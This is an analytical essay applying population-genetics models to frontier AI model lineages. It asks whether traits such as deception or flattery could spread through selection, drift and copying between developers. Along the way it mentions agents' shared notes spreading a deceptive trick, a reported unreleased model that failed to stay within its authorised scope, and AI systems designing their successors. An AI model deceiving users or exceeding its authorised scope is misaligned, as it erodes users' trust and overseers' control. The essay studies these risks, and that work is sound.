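Eicher treats whole models as the individuals and draws each parent with a probability proportional to e^(βF), where F is the model's fitness score and β sets the strength of selection. A model that scores d higher than a rival leaves, on average, e^(βd) times as many successors. If βd is 0.1, the selection coefficient s is about 0.105. The simulated population has a clear size and s because Eicher wrote the rule by which models reproduce.

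Nobody wrote such a rule for the AI industry, so the question is whether developers' behaviour comes close to one. Dalla Riva adapts Lewontin's conditions to this case. Successors must inherit much of their parents' structure, such as weights, architecture, training recipe or data. Lineages must differ because of changes they pass on. Developers must be more likely to copy, keep or build on lineages that do better in use, and a lineage's success must depend on how the whole model performs across the tasks people give it.

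Frontier lineages plausibly meet these conditions, but the Wright–Fisher model requires more. According to Dalla Riva, an AI model's fitness must depend only on its own performance and not on which other models are common. Developers must choose parents in proportion to fitness. Offspring must resemble their parents except for changes that follow fixed probabilities, and each generation must depend only on the one before it.

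He doubts that commercial markets satisfy all these assumptions. He finds them more plausible for the populations of very small language models that he bred in controlled experiments, and he offers the framework as a source of hypotheses rather than a description of the industry. He considers some departures from the assumptions harmless, because developers who borrow each other's architectures, train one model on another's outputs or deliberately engineer improvements may only reach the same target sooner. He considers departures serious when they change the target, which happens when fitness depends strongly on the mix of competitors, when users' wants change rapidly, or when engineering changes what the models are optimised for.

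All three seem likely at the frontier. An excellent coding model, for instance, earns its developer less if four rivals are equally good. The Wright–Fisher model's rule for choosing parents also fits badly. Under that rule, a developer whose model did poorly would often build its next one on a more successful rival's. In practice each company mostly builds on its own last model, so a strong lineage and a mediocre one may each leave a single successor. The stronger lineage's advantage is then mainly in customers, revenue and computing power.

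If the Wright–Fisher assumptions fail, nobody can use them to show that deception will spread among frontier lineages, but the exact one-over-Ne threshold also loses its basis, because it comes from the same model. A weaker version of the small-numbers argument still holds. When only a few lineages compete, events unrelated to a trait can decide whether it spreads, because there are too few lineages for those events to average out.

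Gilestro ran a small experiment of this kind with real language models. He started three lineages from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and taught each the same six skills, one per generation, in different orders. In one version, he replaced the lowest-scoring lineage with a copy of the highest-scoring one after every generation. This raised average accuracy early on, but lineages that never merged with others reached almost the same final accuracy with selection (0.804) as without it (0.796). He explains that every lineage eventually received every skill, so selection could only speed up progress towards a common ceiling. We can learn little from this experiment about traits such as deception, which some lineages might never acquire.

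His experiments on merging two models by averaging their weights also bear on what a lineage inherits. Models that had learned different skills usually merged well, even after long separate training. Merging failed when the models had learned conflicting ways of answering the same kind of question, such as "yes/no" and "1/2" for a choice between two options. Gilestro concludes that the unit of inheritance is such a convention, more than a body of facts or a set of weights. Honesty about one's own mistakes could be a convention of this kind. If so, a company could pass it on by training a new model on an old one's answers, without copying any weights.

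The population of whole models may be larger inside a laboratory. A developer that trains many variants and releases one chooses among models that differ and will pass on their differences. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* classes this as Darwinian evolution and uses "Lamarckian" for improvements that one model learns and its successors inherit. The candidates count as individuals, but the developer uses tests to decide which of them leave successors, so this selection is part of how a company designs its models.

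Models with publicly released weights form a far larger population, because anyone can modify them and publish the result. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. It finds that, judging by their descriptions, models adapted from the same parent resemble each other more than they resemble the parent, which suggests that people change them quickly and in consistent directions.

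At the frontier, counting developers gives nearly the same number as counting lineages, because each lineage usually belongs to one company. Developers are the better unit to count for traits that depend on a company's staff, testing routines or business model, because such traits can persist when the company trains a new model from scratch. A company that earns money from the time people spend with its chatbot may make each of its models flattering, whatever weights it starts from.

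### A million copies of one model

A popular model can run as a million copies at once, each serving a different user. If each copy counted as an individual, the threshold would fall to about one in a million, and the small-numbers argument would fail.

All copies of a model have the same weights, so no copy is inherently more deceptive than another, although some may deceive and others not because their users ask different things. If one copy does well and another badly, the next model does not inherit more from the successful one. A model with a million running copies therefore counts as one individual. The copies' performance still matters because it affects whether the model succeeds and whether developers want to build new models from it.

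Biologists have the same counting problem with plants that spread by sending up new shoots. Pando, an aspen in Utah, has about 47,000 trunks that all grew from a single seed, and a geneticist would normally count them as one individual.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) applies this reasoning to a language model that copies its own weight file. Perfect copies do not evolve, so the paper describes a model that writes a program to load its parent's weights, mutate them and save the result as its offspring. Each offspring writes a small controller for a block-catching task, and its score on the task is its fitness. The copies differ, and their own offspring inherit the differences.

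By contrast, Lo and Zhao appear to count each running AI instance as an individual. They define an instance as a fixed amount of computing power, and a lineage as all the instances that share an inherited policy. But they also treat each lineage as a continuum of instances, so accidents that affect single instances cancel out completely. The number of instances measures the lineage's computing power, and chance enters the model through failures that all the instances of a lineage share.

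The copies' fortunes would cancel out only partly, because what happens to one copy tends to happen to others. If the successes of any two copies had a correlation of just 0.01, a million copies would average out luck no better than 100 independent ones. Averaging over even 100 would make the lineage's overall success a better guide to the quality of its model, since a few unlucky conversations could not make the lineage fail. But the copies would still form only one lineage, and averaging over them would not protect it from a lawsuit or a shortage of chips.

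Copies of a model count as individuals once they differ in ways that later copies inherit. Developers may train the next model on the current one's conversations, which would let some copies influence the successor more than others. All those conversations would still train a single successor, so they are a population of training samples within one lineage.

Notes that AI agents keep for later sessions are a harder case for the small-numbers argument. If other copies of the model reuse the notes that worked, then the notes vary, get copied and succeed at different rates, even though every copy of the model has the same weights. The population of notes could have millions of members and a new generation every few hours, so selection could spread a useful but deceptive trick through it within weeks. The trick would outlast the model only if the developer or the agents themselves passed the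 notes on to its successor.

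## How many frontier AI lineages there effectively are

The small-numbers argument treats frontier lineages as a population of about five. Counting AI companies can't confirm that figure, because effective population size (Ne) also depends on how unevenly the lineages contribute to the next generation. Ne is often far below the headcount, but it can also be higher. Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, cite a survey of species in which Ne ranged from 0.19 times the headcount for a pine tree to 3.69 times for a mosquito.

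### Ne in an uneven population

Suppose the new bakers in the town of five choose a starter by convenience. Each has a 60% chance of going to the bakery beside the station and a 10% chance of going to each of the other four. The probability that two new bakers have the same parent is 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40. In a Wright–Fisher town of N bakeries it would be 1/N, so this town drifts as if it had only 2.5. In general,

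Ne = 1/Σp²,

where p is each parent's chance of supplying any given newcomer. Economists use the same formula for the effective number of firms in a market. The station's influence counts as luck as long as it has nothing to do with how the starter behaves.

Sometimes we know how many successors each parent left but not the chances behind those numbers. For a population of constant size, Deffner and colleagues then use

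Ne = (N − 1)/σ²,

where σ² is the variance in the number of successors. If the five starters supply 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0 new bakeries, the variance is 1.2 and Ne is 4/1.2, or about 3.3. In a Wright–Fisher town of five the expected variance is 0.8, which gives an Ne of 5, as it should.

If the population changes size over t generations, its long-run Ne is roughly the harmonic mean of the sizes:

Ne = t / (1/N₁ + 1/N₂ + … + 1/Nₜ).

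Small generations have the most effect on this average. Deffner and colleagues describe a population of 1,000 that fell to 10 people ten generations ago and then recovered. Its Ne is about 92, although its arithmetic mean size over that period was about 900.

Biologists have several definitions of Ne, which usually agree. The inbreeding version measures how often two members of a generation share a parent, and the variance version measures how much a variant's share changes by chance from one generation to the next. They differ when the population grows or shrinks. Suppose ten new developers each build on one of two publicly released models, chosen at random, and one of the two flatters its users. On average, half of all pairs of developers will share a parent, so the inbreeding Ne is 2. But the share of flattering models among the new ones will be 50%, give or take 16 points, as it would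 in a population of ten, so the variance Ne is 10.

A third version, the coalescent Ne, describes how quickly ancestral lines merge when biologists trace a population back over many generations. Biologists usually estimate it from the genetic diversity of living organisms. Estimating it for frontier AI would require a family tree of everything developers borrowed from one another, and developers keep most of that secret. The variance version suits the small-numbers argument best because the one-over-Ne threshold compares selection with random variation in a trait's share.

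### Developers near the frontier

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a developer ten points behind is eight or nine months behind.

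At the start of August 2026 Anthropic held the top score, 162.5, and OpenAI was less than a point behind. If the frontier includes only developers within five points of the top score, it contains just those two. A seven-point cutoff adds the Chinese developers Moonshot (157.3) and Alibaba (156.4), for a total of four. A ten-point cutoff adds Google, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI, for a total of eight, and Z.ai misses it by half a point.

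The ranking also depends on the benchmarks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that publishes a rival index, ranked the leading developers in September as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI (its name for xAI), Moonshot, Z.ai and Google. Six of these seven are also among Epoch's eight, but Meta ranks seventh on Epoch's index and Google ranks fifth. The gaps between developers are wide on both indexes. Artificial Analysis gave the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI 53 points each, Meta's 48, Alibaba's 40 and DeepSeek's 36.

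Counting product names can overstate the number of lineages. Anthropic sells its most capable system as both Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable, so they count as one member of one lineage.

On Epoch's scores, only OpenAI and Anthropic were within ten points of the best model at the start of August 2023, leaving aside a version of Meta's Llama 2 that Stability AI had adapted. Eight developers were that close a year later, seven in 2025 and eight in 2026. The harmonic mean of these four counts is 4.5, so "about five" is a reasonable summary of the past three years. It is less secure as an estimate for the next ten years, because the low count for 2023 lowers the average. If the frontier keeps eight members, the threshold falls to s = 0.125,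 and if only the two leaders matter, it rises to 0.5.

### Companies that have led

Leading the frontier may matter more than being near it, and few companies have led it. In Epoch's table, which runs to the start of September 2026, 18 models set a new overall record, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI built 13 of them, Anthropic three and Google two. If we use these shares as p, the effective number of leaders is 1/(0.72² + 0.17² + 0.11²), or about 1.8.

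Other ways of counting give similar results. One is to exclude OpenAI's Pro versions, which arguably should not count as separate models because they spend more computing power on each question. Another is to use Epoch's separate records for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for all other models. A third is to count the days each company spent in the lead.

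| Way of counting | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall records | 13 | 3 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Overall records, without OpenAI's Pro versions | 11 | 3 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Separate records for reasoning and other models | 14 | 4 | 5 | 2.2 |
| Days in the lead | 1,020 | 208 | 39 | 1.5 |

The individual records are less certain than the totals. Epoch AI warns that a model's score may shift slightly when new data on other models arrive, because it fits all the scores together. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, 161 to 160. Another edition of Epoch's table from about the same time had GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3, and the September edition has Fable 5 ahead by 0.8. Each score has a margin of error of about three points either way, so either model could be ahead. If Fable 5 lost its record, the effective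 number would fall from 1.8 to 1.6.

The lead has changed about half as often between companies as between models. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counted 17 changes of leading model since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. In eight of those changes, according to the September table, OpenAI beat its own previous model. The other nine moved the lead from one company to another, each time to or from OpenAI.

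None of these effective numbers is an effective population size (Ne), because setting a record doesn't by itself make rivals' next models descend from the record-holder's. A figure of 1.8 would be the Ne only if every developer built its next model by copying a record-holder, and each company held the record as often as in the past.

### Entrants, exits and mergers

In August 2024, eight developers were within ten points of the top: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, and Microsoft. Two years later, Mistral was 20 points behind, and Microsoft had no scored model newer than December 2024. xAI and Moonshot had taken their places.

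Meta left the frontier and came back. In July 2024 its largest Llama 3.1 model was one point behind the leader, but in April 2025 its best Llama 4 model was nearly 12 points behind. Meta then set up a new laboratory, which released Muse Spark in April 2026, six points behind the leader at the time. Depending on how much of Llama's data, code and methods Meta reused for Muse Spark, either the Llama lineage continued under a new name or it ended and Meta started a new one.

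Several lineages further from the top have no recent models on Epoch's list. It has none from the Chinese developer Baichuan after September 2023, none from 01.AI, also Chinese, after March 2024, and none from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, after May 2024. Epoch may only have stopped scoring their models, but none of the three was a serious contender by then.

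Mergers have also reduced the number of lineages. Google combined its research groups Google Brain and DeepMind in 2023, and by the end of that year Gemini had replaced its PaLM models. In the same year, Databricks, which had released its own model, Dolly, bought MosaicML, the maker of the MPT models. The Wright–Fisher model does not include mergers, in which a successor has two parents.

New entrants tend to arrive close to the frontier. The first xAI model on Epoch's list was six points behind the leader in December 2024, and the first from Moonshot was seven points behind in July 2025. The start-up Thinking Machines joined the list in July 2026 with a model 12 points, or about ten months, behind. Newcomers could hardly do this if they had to discover everything for themselves, so they must inherit a great deal from existing lineages.

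### When every company replaces its own model

In the Wright–Fisher model, lineages drift because some happen to leave several successors and others leave none, but AI companies mostly build on their own previous models. If five developers each leave exactly one successor, the variance in successor number, σ², is zero and the effective population size, (N − 1)/σ², is infinite, so the lineages don't drift, however few there are.

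Selection, like drift, requires lineages to leave different numbers of successors, so it can't take over when those differences are absent. If the flattering lineage and the honest one each leave exactly one successor, s is zero, and all change comes from companies altering their own models. The formula 1/Σp² doesn't account for this because it assumes that each newcomer chooses its parent independently, so it gives an Ne of 5 for five equal shares.

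This is the most serious objection to the premise that there are effectively five lineages. The conclusion of the small-numbers argument still holds, since selection that cannot act among lineages cannot spread deception among them, but the reason changes. Five lineages that always replace themselves would be unpredictable from evolutionary theory because they do not compete for places, not because of chance.

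In practice, lineages occasionally drop out. Suppose one of five lineages ends and an offshoot of another takes its place. If this happens once per generation, σ² is 0.4 and Ne is 10. If it happens once every four generations, Ne is 40 and the threshold is only s = 0.025.

Rare vacancies lower that threshold, but they also shrink s, because a better lineage can spread only when a place comes free. The two effects cancel, so a trait's chance of taking over is the same as in the Moran model, however rarely vacancies arise. With s = 0.5, one lineage's trait has a 0.38 chance of taking over all five places. Rare vacancies only slow the process. If no lineage has an advantage, it takes 16 vacancies on average before all five lineages descend from one.

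Places at the frontier seem to open up rarely. Newcomers took two of the eight places within ten points of the top between August 2024 and August 2026, or one a year. If we treat each newcomer as the offshoot of a single existing lineage, which exaggerates how fast lines of descent merge, two lineages chosen at random would still have a 70% chance of being unrelated after ten years at that rate. In the Wright–Fisher town of five, that chance was 7% after a dozen generations. So a decade is too short for either luck or selection to spread one lineage's traits to all the others, if those traits pass only from a company's old model to its new one.

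Companies can also grow at different rates without any dropping out. Measured by share of users or computing power, a strong lineage may leave a successor twice as large as its predecessor, and a weak one a successor half as large. The same formula applies, with σ² now describing how much luck alters a lineage's growth. If luck typically changes growth by half its expected value, five equal lineages have an Ne of 5/0.5², which is 20. If luck typically changes growth by its whole expected value, Ne is 5.

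An Ne of 20 would put the threshold at s = 0.05, and that low threshold applies here because companies can gain users in every generation without waiting for a rival to fail. The argument for a threshold of 0.2 therefore depends on an assumption about luck as well as the number of companies. Luck at the frontier includes chip shortages, lawsuits, failed training runs and the departure of key staff, and Meta's fall and recovery within two years suggests that its effects can be large. But a company's results also partly reflect skill, which we could mistake for luck.

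### Copying between lineages

A trait can spread even if every company survives and keeps its size, because developers copy one another. The study of cultural evolution applies population genetics to customs, tools and skills. Luigi Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, who founded its mathematical theory, modeled people as learning from others as well as from their parents. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* describes how they separated natural selection, in which carriers of different variants have different birth or death rates, from cultural selection, in which learners prefer to copy some variants. Flattery could spread by cultural selection if developers saw that a rival's flattering chatbot was popular and trained their own to match.

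One way AI developers can copy each other is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had extra safeguards for queries touching on distillation, and Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reported that the company strengthened its defences again in November 2026. Anthropic evidently expects distillation attempts, but the safeguards don't show how often they succeed.

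Developers also train on much of the same public text, which now includes the output of each other's models. People carry methods between companies when they change jobs, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Methods also spread through published papers and openly released models.

The effect of this copying on Ne depends on whom developers copy. Deffner and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 people in which only R people, chosen anew each generation, served as role models. The variance in successors was (N − 1)/R, so Ne was R. If a thousand small developers take a training method from three published recipes, Ne for that method is about three.

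The same approach works for five frontier lineages. Suppose that in each generation a developer keeps its own version of a trait with a certain probability and otherwise copies another developer's. The chance that two developers took the trait from the same predecessor gives the Ne for that trait. That chance depends on whether developers copy a random rival or all copy one leader, chosen at random each generation.

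| Chance that a developer copies the trait in one generation | Ne, copying a random rival | Ne, copying the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | no limit | no limit |
| 10% | 21 | 22 |
| 20% | 11 | 10 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 100% | 5.3 | 1 |

An Ne of about five fits traits that developers often copy from random rivals. It is too high for traits they usually copy from the leader and too low for traits they rarely copy. Rare copying makes Ne large, but as with rare vacancies, this doesn't help selection much, because a popular trait gains only when someone copies it. Deffner and colleagues stress that each cultural trait in a population has its own effective size. A technique that raises benchmark scores may have an Ne near one, because everyone adopts it from whoever showed that it works, while companies may hardly ever copy each other's attitudes to user privacy.

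Traits that did not contribute to the leader's success can also spread by hitchhiking when developers copy it. If developers distil a model because it writes good code, their own models may acquire its habit of hiding mistakes. With an Ne near one, any of the leader's traits can become typical of the whole frontier within a generation or two. Since OpenAI has set most of the records, its models' incidental habits have had the most chances to spread this way, though some of its lead may come from traits that others would want to copy anyway.

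Luck can matter even when developers copy the best model. *Unbiased Cultural Transmission in Time-Averaged Archaeological Assemblages* (2012) points out that drift is separate from the rule learners follow, and occurs in any finite population where chance affects transmission, even if learners are biased or selection is acting. Among five developers, a few weeks' difference in release dates can determine which model is best when the others look for one to copy.

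Diversity is easier to preserve than these small values of Ne suggest. *Cultural Transmission on the Taskscape* gives the standard result that, without selection, a trait's long-run diversity depends on 2Neμ, where μ is the chance that a copy introduces a new variant. Developers change their recipes deliberately and often, so μ is high, and even a small population can hold several variants. In the simulations by Deffner and colleagues, slight migration between two populations also raised diversity considerably without changing Ne. When people could learn from the other population without moving there, the inbreeding Ne rose but the variance Ne did not.

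Secrecy limits copying, which keeps the lineages different for longer, but it also cuts off ideas from outside. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) modelled a similar effect among people who learn a skill from the most skilled person they can find. When everyone could learn from everyone, the strategy that gave individuals the best immediate results took over, although it reduced variety. Strong boundaries between groups could favour the strategy that preserved variety. The groups in the model are human communities, so the parallel with AI companies is loose.

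Copying also affects how we should interpret similarity. If five developers' models all flatter their users, competition may have rewarded flattery in five separate cases, or the developers may have learned from the same web pages, hired from the same laboratory or distilled the same model. If shared sources like these give any two developers' models a correlation of 0.5 in how much they flatter, the five cases carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Copying could still reflect strong cultural selection, if developers copied flattery because users liked it. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know when each company's models acquired the habit and what its staff were trying to achieve.

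Deffner and colleagues also simulated conformity, in which learners disproportionately copy whatever is already common. When strong conformity began, Ne dropped sharply because nearly everyone copied the few people who carried popular variants. It then recovered almost to the full headcount of 1,000, because by then nearly everyone had the same variant and it no longer mattered whom a learner copied. The recovered Ne does not measure how strongly selection could act on the trait. If every frontier developer adopts the same training method, neither selection nor drift can change how common it is among them until one of them tries something different.

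## What counts as a generation, and how many fit into a decade

The one-over-Ne threshold applies to an advantage per generation, so the small-numbers argument depends on the number of generations as well as the number of lineages. Its third premise is that there are about a dozen generations per decade. Generations were easy to count in the town of bakeries, but names like GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon don't show which AI model is the child of which.

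### What each kind of step passes on

The most visible step is a new version number. OpenAI changed the whole number from GPT-5 to GPT-6, but only the decimal from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. Companies choose these numbers partly for marketing, so they are a loose guide to inheritance. OpenAI kept the 4 in GPT-4o, released in May 2024, even though it described it as a new model trained end to end on text, images and sound.

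A new pretraining run is a clearer break. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Developers normally start it from random weights, so the new model inherits none of its parent's weights. It still inherits the company's data, code and methods, and often some text that the parent wrote. A tendency to flatter could pass to the new model through that text, or through scoring rules the company reuses.

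Further training adjusts an existing model's weights. The new model keeps nearly all of its parent's knowledge and behavior, so this step copies traits most faithfully.

A count of every public release also includes smaller and cheaper models, which may be siblings rather than successors. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, the company trained both models with methods similar to those it used for the larger GPT-6 Astra. They may not share any of Astra's weights, however. Some releases add no new model, as when Anthropic sells one model as both Claude Fable and Claude Mythos.

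For selection between companies, the timing of a step matters as much as what it passes on. Customers, investors or rivals need time to respond to a model's traits before the company settles the design of its successor. OpenAI's *Changelog* dates GPT-6 Sol to 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol to 29 September. OpenAI can't have designed the second in response to a week of sales of the first, so the two count as one generation for this purpose.

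### Releases since the start of 2024

OpenAI's changelog gives release dates for its recent models, and endoflife.date, a volunteer-run website that tracks how long companies support their software, gives them for the older ones. The best source for Anthropic is its *Model deprecations*, which lists the earliest date on which the company might withdraw each model. That date is one year after release for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.2, whose release dates Anthropic announced separately, so the list can also be used to date releases. Google's dates come from its announcements and its table of model lifecycles.

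The table covers January 2024 to 17 November 2026. A "top model" is one that its maker presented as its most capable at release, excluding specialised versions and versions that differ only in using more computing power on each question.

| What counts as a generation | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| New whole-number version | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| New top model | 11 | 14 | 8 |
| Any new language model on public sale | 54 | 25 | 15 or more |

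The table has no row for new pretraining runs because the companies don't disclose which releases began with one. If most whole-number versions start a new run and most decimal versions don't, the number of new runs lies between the first two rows. The top models include both kinds, so their count is also an upper limit on further rounds of training on the leading model.

Some of the choices are debatable. Anthropic sells its Opus models alongside the more expensive Fable line, and counting Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 as top models would raise its total to 16. Google releases many small models, some only as previews, so its count of 15 is a minimum.

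The three companies are introducing top models faster, with 7 in 2024, 12 in 2025 and 14 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. OpenAI introduced twelve in the three years and eight months from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra. If each new top model counts as a generation, OpenAI has already gone through the dozen generations that the small-numbers argument allows for a decade.

The gaps between whole-number versions have been steadier. GPT-6 arrived 13 months after GPT-5, Claude 5 about 13 months after Claude 4, and Gemini 4 about 10 months after Gemini 3. At that pace, a dozen steps take about 10 to 13 years.

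More frequent releases have also meant smaller improvements. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's best score rose by about 12 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and the start of August 2026. That gain came from five new top models, an average of 2.4 points each, which is less than the three-point margin of error on a single score.

### Old models that stay on sale

New models rarely replace their predecessors immediately. GPT-4 remained available to developers until 23 October 2026, seven weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out, while GPT-5.3 Chat lasted only five months. Google kept Gemini 1.5 Pro-002 available for exactly one year, according to its *Model versions and lifecycle*.

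In mid-November 2026, Anthropic had 17 active model names. These represented 14 different models, because each of the three Fable models had a Mythos twin. Six successive Opus models, from 4.5 to 5.5, were active at the same time.

When generations overlap, biologists measure generation length as the average age of parents when their offspring are born. Human generations last somewhat under thirty years, although people often live to eighty. If Opus 4.8 was the parent of Opus 5, it was eight weeks old when Opus 5 was released, although Anthropic will keep it available for at least a year. Anthropic has deprecated most of its models about a year after release, so counting retirements would give far fewer generations than counting releases.

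Overlap can lengthen generations if a company returns to an older model. Suppose a developer builds three specialised versions of a base model over a year, then builds its next flagship from the original base. The flagship is one generation from the base, however many releases came between them. Companies publish too little about their models' ancestry to show how common this is.

Overlap also means that selection takes longer to affect users. If a company stopped its new models from flattering people, its older models would still do so for a year or more, so the share of conversations containing flattery would fall more slowly than the share of new models that flatter.

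### Models that never reach the public

OpenAI publicly released GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra but no GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The next Astra on sale was GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra* compares with GPT-6 Astra as its predecessor.

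Whether GPT-6.1 Astra counts as a generation depends on what OpenAI did with it. If GPT-6.2 Astra started from its weights, GPT-6.1 Astra was an unreleased ancestor, and a count of releases misses a generation. If OpenAI discarded it and started again from GPT-6 Astra, it left no descendants. If OpenAI kept only some of its data or training methods, it was a partial parent.

Companies also use unreleased versions for their own work. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a team of agents, running on an earlier version of Fable 5.2, that rewrote a critical piece of the company's software in another programming language. There may be many such versions between two public models. They give a trait more chances to change, but customers cannot choose between models they never see, so these versions add no generations to the competition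 between companies.

### Ten years under each definition

The simplest projection assumes that the present companies survive, keep their current pace and do not pause for long. The ranges below run from the slowest of the three companies to the fastest, except for pretraining runs, where the pace is a guess.

| What counts as a generation | Assumed pace | Generations in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-number version | Average since 2024 | 7 to 10 |
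| New pretraining run | One every 6 to 12 months | 10 to 20 |
| New top model | Average since 2024 | 28 to 49 |
| New top model | Pace of 2026 | 34 to 68 |
| Any public release | Average since 2024 | 52 to 188 |

About a dozen generations per decade is a reasonable figure for whole-number versions or pretraining runs, but much too low for top models. The pace may also change. If the number of top models per company doubled every two years, each company would produce about 475 in a decade. By the end it would be introducing one every two days, which is hard to imagine if each needs a separate round of testing.

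These differences matter less than they seem to, because dividing a decade into more generations does not add any selection. Suppose flattery helps one company's user base grow by 20% a year relative to a rival's. If a generation lasts a year, the selection coefficient s is 0.2. If the company releases six models a year and each counts as a generation, s is about 0.03 per generation. In both cases, the ratio of the company's user base to its rival's grows by a factor of 6.2 over ten years.

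The balance between selection and drift also stays the same if chance events occur at a fixed rate per year. Lawsuits and chip shortages, for example, don't become six times as common when a company releases six times as many models. Each short generation then contains a sixth of the year's luck, so Ne per generation is six times larger, and the threshold falls in proportion to s. But if each release adds its own risk, because any new model might disappoint its users, more releases bring more luck each year and drift becomes stronger relative to selection. Faster releases would favour selection only if they made customers more responsive, for example by giving them more occasions to switch.

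For competition between lineages, the most useful definition of a generation is the time a market response takes to reach the next design. Six months to a year seems plausible, which gives 10 to 20 generations in a decade. Within one company's line, the count should be several times higher, because each further round of training can alter a trait before any customer has reacted.

### Could millions of generations pass in a lifetime?

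Hendrycks predicts millions, or even billions, of AI generations in a human lifetime. He assumes that AI systems could modify copies of their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour, fitting several generations into a few minutes.

A million generations in 80 years would mean one every 42 minutes, and a billion would mean one every two and a half seconds. Since 2024, each of the three companies has released a new top model about every three months on average. At that rate, there would be about 300 generations in 80 years, and a million would require releases more than 3,000 times as often.

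Today's largest training runs are too slow and expensive for a million generations to fit into a lifetime. They take weeks or months, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. At $100 million each, a million runs would cost $100 trillion, close to the yearly output of the world economy. If better methods cut the cost a thousandfold, the total would be $100 billion over a lifetime, which large companies could afford, so in the long run cost is a weaker limit than time.

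Testing a model takes time even when computers are cheap. NDTV Profit reports that Fable 5.2 can work independently for hours or days, and testers can't find out in 42 minutes whether a model does three days of work well. They can run a thousand tasks at once, but they can't make a single long task finish sooner. Traits such as keeping customers for years take even longer to evaluate. If generations lasted only 42 minutes, models could be selected only for success at short tasks.

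Safety checks add more time. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran further evaluations and decided that the model needed stronger safeguards, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains. Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to selected cybersecurity companies in late October 2026 and to everyone else on 10 November, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*. Hendrycks expects competition to push companies toward skipping such checks. His prediction of very short generations therefore depends partly on his prediction that safety measures will erode.

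The quick steps must also pass on differences, because perfect copies do not evolve. If an AI agent edits a program each time it restarts the program, keeps the versions that work and builds on them, the steps count as generations. This is simplest for things that take little effort to change, such as the notes that agents reuse, which could plausibly go through millions of generations, perhaps within a few years. But those steps do not change the model's weights, so they are not generations of the model itself.

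Very short generations with inherited differences and a steady s would undermine the small-numbers argument, even with only five lineages. Suppose a new variant appears in one lineage every ten generations, and half of the variants give an advantage of s = 0.1 while the other half give an equally large disadvantage. In the Moran model, a helpful variant has a 24% chance of taking over and a harmful one has a 16% chance. A dozen generations would produce about one variant, which would probably disappear. A million generations would produce 100,000 variants, of which about 12,000 helpful and 8,000 harmful ones would take over. Selection would then reliably set the overall direction, even though the fate of each variant would still depend on chance.

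Hendrycks is right that enough generations can make up for a small population. But his claim that generations matter rather than years holds only if the amount of selection per generation stays roughly the same. Companies can shorten their generations just by releasing smaller improvements more often, which does not change the amount of selection per year.

### Are AI researchers shortening the generations?

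AI systems could shorten the time between models by doing the research themselves. In the extreme case, which Harris models, they design their own successors. Both leading companies reported progress toward this in 2026. Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, compared with under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings.

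In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed had needed human intervention. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, its first public model at that level, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

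There is less independent evidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, but the outcome fits the companies' accounts, in which AI systems are better at carrying out research than at judging it.

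The release dates don't yet show that this work has shortened generations. The number of new top models rose from 7 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, before Claude led even 1% of Anthropic's research. At the 2026 pace, the full-year figure would be about 16, a smaller proportional rise than the year before. Competition could also explain the increase. CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up* links Anthropic's broader range of products to its planned stock-market listing and describes rivals releasing models rapidly. Some of the extra releases may divide the same progress into smaller steps.

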